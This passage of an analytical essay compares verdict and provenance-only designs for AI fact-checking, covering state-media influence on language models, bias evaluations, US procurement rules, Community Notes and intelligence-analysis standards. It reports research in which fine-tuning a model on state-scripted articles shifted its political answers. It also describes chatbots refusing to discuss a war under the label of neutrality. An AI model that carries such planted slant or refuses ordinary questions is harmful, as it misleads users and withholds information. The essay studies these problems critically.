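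A provenance-only design is meant to avoid taking a position, while a verdict design can at best apply the same standard to everyone. Neither can guarantee that people on every side will accept the result.

### When one side makes more false claims

Suppose parties A and B make 100 claims each, and 30 of A's claims and 10 of B's are false. An analyst judges each claim without considering which party made it, and is right 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false.

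| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims it calls false | 27 | 9 |
| True claims it calls false | 7 | 9 |
| Total it calls false | 34 | 18 |

Party A's supporters will notice that the analyst calls their side's claims false almost twice as often. To satisfy them by rejecting only 18 of A's claims, the analyst would have to let at least 12 false ones pass. Party B's supporters can also complain that half of the "false" verdicts against their party are wrong, compared with about a fifth of those against A. The analyst favours neither party. B makes more true claims, giving the analyst more chances to reject one by mistake.

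A provenance-only analyst gives no verdicts, but it has a similar problem if it shows existing fact-checks. It will show more fact-checks that criticize party A unless it hides some.

Hegemann, in *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, cites evidence that conservative and pro-Trump users of X were much more likely to share links to low-quality sites, so fact-checkers flagged them more often. In a 2019 survey, 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. To detect bias, a tester would have to check whether the analyst rejects true claims, and accepts false ones, as often for one party as for the other.

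### Asmolov's case for showing competing interpretations

Asmolov, who works on digital media at King's College London, thinks AI should stop trying to settle politically contested questions. His first reason is that people may not accept its judgments. In a war, each side has its own fact-checkers, and people use them to confirm what they already believe. Corrections have modest effects on average and often don't reach the people most likely to believe the falsehood. Some people reject a correction because it threatens their sense of who they are.

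Governments then adopt fact-checking themselves. Russia runs its own fact-checking sites and has also recruited the public. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a state-sponsored project called Coronafake had users collect news reports that contradicted the official account, including reports on casualty numbers.

AI gives governments more to gain from controlling how claims are judged. When volunteers check a claim together, onlookers can see them disagree, but a language model gives one answer, which many people treat as neutral, and outsiders can't see how it got there. A government that influences the model's training or deployment can influence that answer. Many governments now seek such control under the name of "AI sovereignty". BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for national AI models in declarations in 2024 and 2025.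 Russia has begun drafting a ban on Western models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

Asmolov predicts that national models will give incompatible accounts of the same events, and that even democracies may add to the problem by building models with their own assumptions about what counts as knowledge. Citizens would then lose the shared facts they need to argue with one another. He therefore wants AI to present an event from several viewpoints and explain the assumptions behind each. It might simulate a debate between recognisable positions, or point out what opposing accounts have in common, such as the suffering of the people involved.

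Some existing projects do part of this. Besides Community Notes, Asmolov mentions Polis, which maps where a group agrees and disagrees, and Ground News and AllSides, which sort news coverage by political leaning. He doesn't present any of them as a working version of his idea, and he worries that fixed categories such as left, centre and right could deepen the divisions they describe.

Asmolov sets limits on the proposal. He calls the coexistence of conflicting interpretations "ambivalence" and distinguishes it from relativism, the view that all claims are equally valid. He holds that evidence still matters and that designers would have to separate real differences of interpretation from falsehoods told in bad faith, which he considers a key difficulty. He wants experiments to test whether such answers improve critical thinking without encouraging relativism. Part of his evidence about AI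 is a claim by the head of TASS that Russia's fact-checking network uses AI to identify false information. Asmolov treats this as a statement of intent, not as proof that the system works.

His diagnosis is more convincing than his remedy. He argues that an AI is less useful to an authoritarian government if it doesn't issue verdicts. That may be true of a foreign model, which the government can only quote. But a government that controls a national model could make it omit the interpretations the government dislikes.

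### False balance and manufactured doubt

The proposal also risks false balance. If an assistant gave equal space to a Russian drone, a stray Patriot and a staged strike as explanations of the monastery fire, the two stories that clear Russia would get two-thirds of the answer. These stories contradict each other, which should make them less credible, but if somebody invented a third that contradicted both, their combined share would rise to three-quarters.

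People who manufacture doubt may be satisfied if readers conclude that nobody can know what happened, even if those readers don't believe any particular story. Asmolov cites Alyukov and Zavadskaya's study of pseudo-fact-checking in wartime Russia, whose title begins "It's not that simple, we don't know the whole truth". A careful list of interpretations could easily leave a reader with the same thought.

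Asmolov suggests keeping verified facts apart from contested interpretations. This would prevent the worst cases of false balance, although sorting the claims is itself a kind of judgment. His approach works best on questions that evidence alone can't settle, such as whether Ukraine should give up territory to end the war. The answer depends on how people weigh sovereignty, security and lives, and readers can learn a lot from seeing how others weigh them.

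Even a plain list of sources requires judgement. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected state media articles from web text that developers use to train language models. To compare Russia and Ukraine, they used 215,984 English-language articles from outlets controlled by the Russian state and 4,066 from outlets controlled by the Ukrainian state. An assistant that picked from these articles at random would show Russian ones 98% of the time. One that showed equal numbers from each country would give each Ukrainian article about 53 times as much weight as each Russian one. The designer has to choose a ratio, and none is obviously neutral.

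The wording of a summary matters too. Li and colleagues found Russian outlets writing that Crimea "rejoined" Russia and Ukrainian ones writing that Russia "annexed" it. An assistant that only quotes both words doesn't tell the reader that Crimea is still Ukrainian under international law.

### The language of the question

The political slant of an answer can depend on the language of the question. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the same questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants saw the answers in unlabelled pairs, translated into the same language, and picked the one more favourable to China's government. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. When the questions weren't about China, they chose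 it about half the time, as expected by chance.

The researchers then used a language model as the judge to compare more models. The gap was larger in bigger models. The Chinese answer was more favourable 84.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, compared with 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. The pattern also held for questions real users asked about Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party.

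Training data probably explains much of the gap. Waight and colleagues found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in an open training collection, or 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

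To test whether scripted Chinese news articles can change a model's answers, researchers gave extra training to Llama 2 13B, a small open model. After training on 6,400 of these articles, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model said yes, but the model trained on 64,000 articles called China a democratic country. Other Chinese news reports on similar subjects had a weaker effect.

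Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The state's wording had spread to other sites, so a provenance-only analyst that listed one of those pages would often name a source with no visible connection to the Chinese government.

Waight and colleagues also found examples outside China. They compared models' answers about 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press had little freedom, the models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Where the press was freest, there was little difference, or the local answers were slightly less favourable. This is a correlation, and something other than state media could explain part of it. The published figures are for old models, but the researchers report replicating the Chinese and cross-country comparisons with the newest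 models available in 2026.

The gap doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth, because the English one could also be slanted. But two people who ask the same question on the same day may get different impressions of a government, and neither will know it.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found a similar effect in models that handle images as well as text. Across 21,708 trials, the models framed the subject as the Chinese state does in 16.0% of replies to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of replies to English ones. The effect of language was about the same across model families. Outright refusals were less common, at 4.1% overall. Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but they may not notice a slanted description.

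### When models read state media before answering

Searching for sources doesn't remove this bias and can add to it. Li and colleagues asked four older models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as which country Crimea belongs to. They gave the models different collections of articles to search before answering.

In one condition, a model searched only state media from the country matching the question's language, such as Russian state media for a question in Russian. Its answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was strongest when the articles were the English versions meant for foreign readers.

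In another condition, the models searched the state media of every country that claimed the territory. Their answers then varied less between languages but agreed least with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the answer key. This is the closest evidence on Asmolov's idea of putting rival accounts side by side, and it is mixed. The comparison is rough because the models had to name one country instead of describing the dispute, and Wikipedia is a debatable authority on who owns a disputed territory.

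Real search tools can draw on much more than state media. State media made up 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each collection of web text, but 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and 17.8% of the Uyghur pages. Someone who asks in Belarusian or Uyghur is therefore more likely to get an answer based on state media.

AI companies are also finding it harder to collect pages from independent public broadcasters. Among English-language state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent publishers blocking the programs that copy web pages. The figures depend on how the outlets are classified, and with 2022 labels the share rose from 33% to 82%. An assistant that shows whatever it can collect may therefore include less from broadcasters such as the BBC and more from outlets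 such as RT.

### Refusing in the name of neutrality

Some national models already restrict what they discuss. Asmolov describes journalists' tests in which two Russian chatbots, GigaChat and YandexGPT, heavily censored the war in Ukraine and Chinese domestic politics. They often refused to answer, citing a restriction or their own neutrality. Chinese models tended to repeat official accounts more directly, although DeepSeek often responded that sensitive Chinese subjects were beyond its scope.

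Asmolov acknowledges that the evidence is incomplete. He suggests that Russian and Chinese models censor each other's sensitive subjects, but Meduza, a news outlet he cites, described DeepSeek in a headline as "fairly straightforward about the war in Ukraine". The tests are also from early 2025, so current models may behave differently.

A chatbot that refuses to discuss a war takes no position on it, but the refusal suits a government that doesn't want its citizens to read about the war. An answer that only showed where claims come from would at least give those citizens some evidence, if it included sources the government dislikes.

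### Who accepts an AI's fact-check?

Republicans, who often distrust professional fact-checkers, seem to respond at least as well to AI fact-checks as to professional ones. Hegemann showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated Facebook feed in September 2025. Each person saw 12 posts endorsing false or misleading statements by Donald Trump and five endorsing true ones. Some posts carried a fact-checking label attributed to AI, to independent fact-checkers or to other users.

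People who engaged with at least one post reacted to, reposted or commented on 57.5% of the misleading posts that had no label. AI labels reduced this by 2.3 percentage points and labels from other users by 2.1. Labels from fact-checkers reduced it by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The difference between AI and fact-checker labels was statistically significant and held up in further checks. Labels also improved discernment, because they slightly increased engagement with true posts while reducing it for false ones.

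Hegemann expected AI to do worse than fact-checkers, partly because in a 2020 study AI labels had made Republicans more willing to share false posts. Hegemann's *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement* (2025) suggests Republicans may now consider AI less biased, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

The effects are small, and engagement is an imperfect measure because it includes comments that dispute the post as well as those that agree with it. The experiment also included no Democrats, so it can't show whether both parties would accept the same AI. The brand may matter more than the technology, since in a survey experiment by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, people split along party lines over Grok but not over Perplexity.

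An analyst can do some good without being accepted by every side, because people can benefit from a fact-checker they don't trust. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans by Cameron Martel and a colleague. Warning labels reduced the sharing of false headlines by about 25% overall and by more than 16% among people with little trust in fact-checkers.

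Fair procedures can also make people more willing to accept a judgement. In another study that Glauser describes, supporters of both US parties generally preferred experts to lay people as judges of misleading content. But they considered a lay jury at least as trustworthy as experts if it was large, represented both parties equally and discussed the case before deciding. AI companies could use such juries to review their rules for choosing sources. Researchers know much less about public views of AI fact-checkers than of human ones.

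### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for bias

OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias by asking a model about the same subject from different sides and comparing the answers. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) and *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describe the tests.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides on 150 topics |
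| Signs of bias | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals | Unequal quality of help, failure to mention opposing views, refusals |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

OpenAI scored answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. Among its older models, o3 had the worst average, at 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models were close to objective on neutral questions but showed moderate bias on emotional ones. Strongly liberal questions affected them more than strongly conservative ones.

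OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1% of responses were political, for example, up to 1% of those could show signs of bias.

Anthropic's main measure was whether a model helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The top four are too close to rank. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to GPT-5, which Anthropic ran without a system prompt, although Gemini was also run without one and did well. Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views in 46% of its answers, the highest share of any model.

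Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to grade even-handedness, which is a weakness. It checked a sample with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude's ratings 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. High agreement between two AI models makes the result more reliable, but the models may share the same blind spots.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that the two models performed similarly to earlier models on prompts about bias and integrity.

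These tests are useful for political arguments, but they don't measure whether an analyst judges each side's factual claims by the same standard. Anthropic's grader looks for equally strong evidence in both answers. If one user asked for evidence that a Russian drone hit the monastery and another asked for evidence that a Patriot did, an honest model would have much more evidence to give the first user and might get a low score. OpenAI partly avoids this by penalising one-sided coverage only on questions with several legitimate viewpoints, but someone still has to decide which questions those are.

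OpenAI also left web search out of its test because separate systems find and select the sources. A provenance-only answer depends almost entirely on those systems, so a good score on this test is very weak evidence that such an answer would be neutral. Both tests used mainly American topics and English prompts, so they would largely miss the differences between languages that Waight and colleagues found.

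### What the US government requires

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two rules for language models that federal agencies buy. The "truth-seeking" rule requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The "ideological neutrality" rule requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". It also bars developers from deliberately building in "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

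The order takes a position, so in that sense it isn't neutral. Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) policies as an example of an ideological dogma.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), tells agencies how to apply the order. New contracts must require compliance, and sellers must provide a usage policy, a technical summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. For some uses, an agency may also ask how the model responds when reliable information conflicts, or what bias tests the seller has run. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

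OMB also lists features that make a model cite its sources or show the provenance of its answers. Agencies may ask about these features but don't have to require them, so the government has not chosen a provenance-only design. Either design could comply under certain conditions.

| Requirement | Verdict design | Provenance-only design |
|---|---|---|
| Answer factual questions truthfully | Verdicts have to be right | Sources have to be relevant and accurately described |
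| Acknowledge uncertainty | It has to abstain or hedge when evidence is weak | It has to say what is missing or disputed |
| No hidden partisan judgements | It has to judge every side by the same standard | It has to choose every side's sources by the same standard |

Moscow's denial contradicts the wreckage in Kyiv, but a model only has to acknowledge uncertainty if the denial counts as "reliable" information, and the rules don't explain how to decide that. The exception for visible judgements could help, because a developer that published its method for ranking sources would at least be open about it.

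Enforcement depends heavily on what sellers report about themselves. Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting sellers evaluate their own models and for paying too little attention to existing contracts. OMB's guidance doesn't cover national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

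The order was still in force in October 2026, but agencies were applying it in different ways. On 20 October, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them standard contract language, according to Harper. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, had loosened its requirements. Will reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) that the agency's new clause, effective 19 October, mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". Sellers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factual questions accurately and objectively. Technology companies had objected to the earlier wording, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

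The GSA clause also lets the government test models for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and stop using a model at any time. The government can therefore check what sellers report, but it is also a party to some of the disputes. Suppose a federal employee asks a model bought under this clause what caused the strike on the school in Minab. The model could accurately report what officials have told the press and add that the Pentagon has not published its findings. That answer would meet the order's truthfulness requirement, but the seller might still worry about losing the contract over it.

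## Can an answer show its sources and still give a judgement?

Since 2007, US intelligence analysts have had to describe their sources and state a conclusion in their reports. Community Notes on X add a judgement to misleading posts, usually with a link to a source, but volunteers decide whether the public sees each note. Other designers propose tracing claims automatically and scoring each source, or asking readers to guess the verdict before they see it. Under any of these designs, someone has to decide when the evidence is strong enough for a judgement and how to serve people who read only the first line.

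### How intelligence analysts write

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a badly flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The National Intelligence University lists it among several estimates whose writers expressed confidence without explaining what they meant by it. After the 9/11 attacks and that estimate, Congress ordered regular reviews of whether analysts properly express uncertainty.

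The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets the rules. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203, analysts have to put their main message first and keep evidence separate from assumptions and judgements. They express likelihood with one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
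| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Analysts state the likelihood of an event separately from their confidence in that estimate, which depends on how good its basis is, including the number and quality of the sources. An analyst can say with high confidence that a tossed coin has a roughly even chance of landing heads. An anonymous report of an explosion might also have a roughly even chance of being true, but the analyst would have low confidence in that estimate. To avoid confusion, ODNI doesn't let analysts put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

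Analysts also have to consider other explanations, say what new information would change their judgement, and explain any change from an earlier report. They aren't supposed to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. An analyst who followed these rules couldn't just show where the claims about the Kyiv monastery come from, because the evidence supports a useful conclusion.

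Under ODNI's companion directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a citation should lead to the most original usable source, and the analyst should describe anything that affects the source's reliability, such as its motives or access to the facts. ODNI also encourages a short summary of which sources matter most and which corroborate or contradict each other. An AI analyst that followed this guidance would tell readers that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded the Foundation to Battle Injustice, and that the dozens of Telegram channels repeating the Patriot story add no evidence for it.

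However, when agencies release a report to the public, they remove the sourcing, so readers have to take the judgement on trust. An AI analyst that works from public web pages has no secret sources to protect. The directives were also written for trained analysts and the officials they serve, so they aren't evidence that ordinary readers would understand the format.

### How Community Notes decides what to show

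Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the formula that X uses to explain each rating:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's. If both lean the same way, the product is positive, and their shared viewpoint accounts for part of a high rating. Only the remaining approval raises *i*ₙ. X shows the note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, the note's viewpoint is near the centre (between −0.5 and 0.5), and it passes some further checks.

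The software also pulls the score towards zero when a note has few ratings. If a note has *k* ratings and its score would settle at *r*, its current score is about *r* × *k*/(*k* + 9). A note that would settle at 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one that would settle at 0.5 needs 36. This stops a few friends from promoting a note, but it also delays good ones. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 waiting notes that had passed the other main checks and found that about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. X shows about 9% of all notes, on average 26 hours after the post.

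A note can also fail even if most raters approve of it. X holds back some of these notes because the approval came mainly from one end of the political spectrum, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the US think tank R Street. Organised groups can exploit this rule. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, kept helpful notes hidden.

When X withholds a note, most users don't learn that anyone proposed it. If pro-Russian raters rejected every note about the monastery, a false post about it would look the same as a post nobody had questioned. Raters vote on whether a note is helpful, so agreement between opposing raters is only indirect evidence that the note is true.

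### When AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, which human contributors then rate in the usual way. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks an AI writer must pass to qualify, none of which tests whether its notes are true. Of its 50 latest notes, at least 95% must have working links and at least 98% must pass a check for abuse. Enough of them must also score well with a model that predicts whether raters will find a note relevant and free of opinion.

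Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5 mini decided whether to write a note. GPT-5 mini declined to write one for 29.0% of posts because they were unlikely to seem misleading and for another 6.9% because there was too little evidence. The researchers compared the AI notes with human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

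| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of notes | 1,614 | 1,332 |
| Median ratings per note | 22 | 51 |
| Shown to the public | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Judged not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Average score from people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Critical ratings tagged "not needed" | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Critical ratings tagged "incorrect" | 24.0% | 22.6% |

X showed fewer of the AI notes, probably because they came later and so collected fewer ratings. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it. When the same people rated all the notes on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

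In Li and Bakker's model of individual ratings, AI notes are rated about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and more neutral language, but they called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come more from sourcing and tone than from accuracy. The "not needed" tags often went to AI notes that corrected a joke.

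R Street found the opposite pattern in the share of notes that X showed. From September 2025 to March 2026, X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes, and the gap was wider for political notes (15.8% against 5.7%). The two results are compatible because Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, whereas R Street's human notes also covered posts that few people had flagged and that probably attracted fewer raters.

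X now runs its own AI writer, which produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that no human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts that displayed one. The system uses past ratings to choose posts, to train one of its writing models and to filter the drafts. It also deletes notes when early ratings suggest they will fail. This saves volunteers' time, but it rewards the AI for predicting approval. If raters on one side usually reject notes about a subject, the AI may drop an accurate note before anyone sees it.

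The raters still make the final decision, but they are choosing among notes from a small number of operators. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible in the first three weeks of May 2026. Faster verdicts may also draw volunteers away. Indicator describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou that found that requests for notes, new notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok became available in X's threads.

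### Tracing claims and scoring sources

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a tool that would let a reader click on any claim and see where it came from. Forethought, a research organisation, describes these steps:

1. Split a document into separate claims, and mark whether each is new or borrowed, and factual or a matter of opinion.
2. Follow the citations backwards to build a tree of sources, and estimate likely links where a writer has cited nothing.
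3. Look for circular citations, adjust for conflicts of interest, and calculate a reliability score for each link in the chain.
4. Store the results in a public database where people can endorse or dispute individual links.

Circular citations can make a claim look well supported when nobody has any evidence for it. For example, a newspaper might cite a blog that cites Wikipedia, which cites the newspaper. A reader would count three sources, but the tool would show that they form a loop with no original evidence. It could also show that every site carrying the Le Point story leads back to a video, and that no link leads to the magazine.

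Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle but warns that the language models' errors could accumulate. If a model traced each link correctly 95% of the time, it would get all five links in a chain right only 77% of the time.

The scores also require judgement. Forethought acknowledges that a claim's origin is largely objective, while a source's credibility is more subjective. Ukraine's Security Service has a conflict of interest over the monastery, but it also had the wreckage. Someone has to decide how many points to deduct for the conflict of interest and how many to add for having the wreckage. For a related tool that rates public figures, Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources they trust on controversial subjects. A reader who chose TASS and one who chose Reuters could then get opposite scores for the same claim. A sentence explaining why the Security Service's evidence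 is credible would be easier to dispute than a score of 7 out of 10.

### Guessing before seeing the verdict

An assistant could show the evidence and ask what the reader thinks before giving its verdict. Researchers call this kind of design cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that it reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most, but people liked and trusted other designs more than the ones that improved their decisions.

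Guessing first may also help people remember the answer. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues had 2,683 people rate 18 true and 18 false headlines. One group saw a "true" or "false" tag before each headline, another saw it alongside the headline, a third saw it just after rating the headline, and a control group saw no tags. When everyone rated the headlines again a week later, people who had seen the tags after rating made 25.3% fewer mistakes than the control group, and those who had seen them alongside made 8.6% fewer. The late tags probably worked as feedback on people's own guesses.

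All the tags in the experiment were correct, though, so it didn't test the effect of wrong ones. If people remember feedback better, they may also remember an AI's mistakes better.

Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the month-long experiment by Rani and colleagues, participants judged every item before the chatbot argued with them, but they got no better at judging news on their own.

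None of these studies tested the full sequence on news, in which people see the evidence, make a guess and then see the AI's verdict. The design would suit a classroom or people who opt in. Someone who wants to know whether to evacuate a city shouldn't have to guess before getting an answer, and when Grok replies in a public thread, other readers can see its verdict without guessing first.

### When to add a verdict

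Suppose an analyst always shows its sources and has to decide whether to add a verdict. Compared with seeing the sources alone, a right verdict benefits the reader by *b* and a wrong one harms the reader by *c*. If the verdict has a chance *p* of being right, the average benefit of adding it is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If a wrong verdict does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 80%, which is also where ODNI's "very likely" begins.

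The 2023 experiment by Si and colleagues on Wikipedia claims gives rough values for *b* and *c*. Adding ChatGPT's explanation and verdict to the passages raised readers' accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 11 when it was wrong. At those values, adding the verdict helps on average if ChatGPT is right more than 11/19, or 58%, of the time. When the verdict replaced the passages, this threshold was 70%, so a verdict can be somewhat less reliable and still help if the evidence appears beside it. But the calculation gives every mistaken belief the same weight, however harmful it is, and a false belief about who committed a war crime may do far more harm than a correct one does good.

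The costs also depend on what the analyst is saying about the claim. The values below are only illustrative.

| Verdict | Harm of an error relative to the benefit of being right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| "False" | 4 times | 80% |
| "Deliberate" | 9 times | 90% |
| "State-run" | 19 times | 95% |

An assistant that wrongly calls a claim false misleads the reader, but evidence about the event can correct the mistake. Wrongly calling the claim a deliberate falsehood also accuses someone of lying, and that person may have no way to prove what they believed. Readers also gain less from learning the motive than from learning that the claim is false. Wrongly blaming a state could inflame a conflict and help its government dismiss accurate accusations later.

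A higher threshold isn't always harder to reach. An analyst can be almost certain that the Russian state was behind the Patriot story but still unsure whether the officials were lying. An assistant should therefore apply each threshold separately, and use the same thresholds for Moscow, Kyiv and Washington.

An assistant's chance of being right has to be estimated from its track record, because models' stated confidence is often too high. If its "90% certain" verdicts are right only 70% of the time, they don't meet an 80% threshold. Assistants have little track record to check on questions of intent, so they should call a claim deliberate only when they have direct evidence, such as a forged logo or a leaked instruction.

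### Three model answers

These made-up answers use ODNI's terms and keep likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. An analyst could answer "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" like this:

> Ukraine didn't bomb it. A Russian drone almost certainly hit the cathedral on 15 June 2026. Ukraine's Security Service showed drone fragments from the site, and eyewitnesses confirmed a direct hit. The Security Service is a party to the war, but Moscow acknowledges attacking Kyiv that night. Russia's Defence Ministry blames a US-made Patriot missile. I'm highly confident because the wreckage matches the eyewitness accounts. Nobody has established whether Russia aimed at the cathedral, or whether the officials who blamed a Patriot knew they were wrong.

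For the question "Did Le Point find 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers living illegally in France?", it could write:

> Le Point almost certainly published no such investigation, and the video with its logo is a forgery. Gwara Media, a Ukrainian outlet, found neither the investigation nor the video on the magazine's website or social media accounts. I'm confident of this because anyone can repeat that check. The number is very likely false too. Ukraine's health ministry, which has an interest in the matter, says France treated 239 Ukrainian patients in four years. Whoever put the logo on the video meant to deceive people. Nobody has established who that was or whether a state was involved. The Telegram channels that spread the story may have believed it.

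And for "Is it disinformation that AI caused the strike on the school in Minab?":

> A strike hit the school on 28 February 2026, and the United States very likely carried it out. Nobody has established whether an AI system caused it. US officials cited in press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Those officials may want to shift the blame, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so I have low confidence in any account of the cause. I wouldn't call the claim that AI caused the strike disinformation, because people who repeat it may sincerely believe it. The Pentagon's report could change this answer.

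The analyst attributes the Patriot story to the Russian state without calling it a lie. It calls the Le Point video a deliberate forgery but doesn't name a state. Asmolov's proposal to separate verified facts from interpretations would allow much of this, but it wouldn't allow a conclusion about the contested parts.

### Readers who stop early

Each of these answers is roughly 80 to 100 words long, which is short enough for a chat app but too long for a reply on X. Li and Bakker's AI notes averaged 36 words and the human notes 27. A shorter version could read: "A Russian drone almost certainly hit the cathedral. Investigators found its wreckage, and eyewitnesses confirmed the hit. Whether Russia aimed at the cathedral is unknown." This 25-word version includes the judgement, the evidence and the main uncertainty. It leaves out that the investigators were Ukrainian, which a sceptical reader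 would want to know, so it should link to the full answer.

Caveats are harder to shorten safely. In NPR's test, Meta AI's warning about the Le Point story came too late for anyone who read only the opening. A caveat that reverses the meaning of the first sentence has to be in that sentence. Less important ones, such as the health ministry's stake in its own figure, can come later.

Some people will read only the verdict, however well the rest is written. They are as exposed to its errors as anyone who asks for a one-word answer. Warren and colleagues found that participants who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. People who trust the AI more may therefore be less likely to check a wrong verdict and more likely to be harmed by it.

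This is a reason to set the threshold with those readers in mind. It is also a reason to open with a sentence that makes sense in a screenshot, such as "A Russian drone almost certainly hit the cathedral", rather than "No", whose meaning depends on how somebody worded the question.

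## How could the two designs be tested?

The fairest way to compare the two designs is to measure what people believe after reading an answer. Scoring the answer itself tends to favour one design, which is the main reason for the dispute over NPR's test of how chatbots handle foreign propaganda.

### The dispute over NPR's scoring

NPR counted a reply as a debunk only if it opened with a clear and accurate answer, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. A reply that only shows where a claim comes from can meet just the second condition, so it fails however good its sources are. A bare "No, that's false" also fails, because it contains no analysis.

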